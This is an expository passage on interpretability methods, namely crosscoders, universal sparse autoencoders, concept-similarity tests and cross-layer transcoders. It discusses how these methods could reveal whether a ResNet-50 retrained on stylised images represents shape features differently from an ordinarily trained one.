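A crosscoder is better suited to that question. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two networks at once. For the same picture, it encodes both networks' responses as one list of feature strengths, then reconstructs each network's responses from that list with a separate set of combinations. Each feature therefore has one combination in the ordinary network, d<sub>IN</sub>, and one in the SIN-trained network, d<sub>SIN</sub>. Their lengths show how strongly each network represents the feature:

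R = ‖d<sub>SIN</sub>‖ / (‖d<sub>IN</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>SIN</sub>‖)

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a paper on language models, uses a score of this kind, where 0.5 means the models share a feature and values near 0 or 1 mean it is specific to one of them. If an outline feature had a length of 0.5 in the ordinary network and 1.0 in the SIN-trained one, R would be 0.67, which would fit the reweighting account. If the lengths were 0.02 and 0.98, R would be 0.98, which would support the new-filter account. If every feature had an R of 0.5 and its combination were unchanged, the difference would have to lie in the classifier.

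The score can err in both directions. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the usual penalty on feature strengths can make shared features look specific to one model, and limits the number of active features instead to avoid this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that crosscoders tend to miss features that are specific to one model, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models at once. Anyone studying SIN-trained networks would need to check that the method can find a known difference.

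Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) carried out such a check with a different matching method in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square added. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of a single species, the common eider, so it helped to predict the label. For the other, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it did not help. The first case resembles fur in photographs, and the second resembles brushwork in stylised pictures.

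For each class, the method summarises one network's responses with ten concepts, then tests how well the other network's responses predict the strength of each one. The method found the planted difference. The first network had a concept that responded to the pink square, and the second network's responses could not predict it, with a similarity close to zero, but they predicted two other concepts well. In real comparisons, such as between a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, most concepts had at least medium similarity, and a few that mattered to one network were nearly absent from the other.

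Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single dictionary of features for three vision models. The features the models shared ranged from colours and curves to parts of animals, and the most widely shared ones tended to be the most important. The method can also generate the image that most activates a given feature in each model. Comparing these images for an ordinary network and a SIN-trained one could show whether a shared "ear" feature no longer includes fur in the SIN-trained network.

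The closest published analogue to retraining on a new kind of picture is a study of forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, used crosscoders to follow features in a vision transformer that learned parts of CIFAR-10 one after another. They distinguish damage to a feature from a failure to read it. A feature is harder to recover if its combination of units overlaps with those of other features, which they measure by

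C<sub>i</sub> = (d<sub>i</sub> · d<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ<sub>j</sub> (d<sub>i</sub> · d<sub>j</sub>)²

Two features of length 1 whose dot product is 0.5 each have C = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a feature that overlaps with no other has C = 1. If C stays at 1 but later layers no longer use the feature correctly, retraining those layers can restore its use. In Masip and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, a feature that the new pictures never activate does not change, apart from gradual fading under some training settings. By the same reasoning, if stylised pictures seldom activate fur features, these features could survive, with little weight on them, in a network retrained from photographs to stylised pictures.

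Matching would still not show which features produce the shape answers. To test this kind of question, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced the strengths of one concept in a network with values predicted from the other network, then passed the result to the classifier. The classifier's output changed most when the concept was important and the other network predicted it badly. The same test could be run on cue-conflict images by replacing the outline features of the SIN-trained ResNet-50 with versions predicted from the ordinary network. If the SIN-trained network still gave shape answers, the ordinary network must already have held the information.

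Tracing those features back to edges, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves, is harder. Transcoders are sparse approximations of a layer's computation, and cross-layer versions show how much a feature in one layer contributes to each later layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that they can replace late layers of a vision transformer with little loss, but that performance degrades when they replace every layer for every image patch. The difficulty is in the early layers, where edges become curves.
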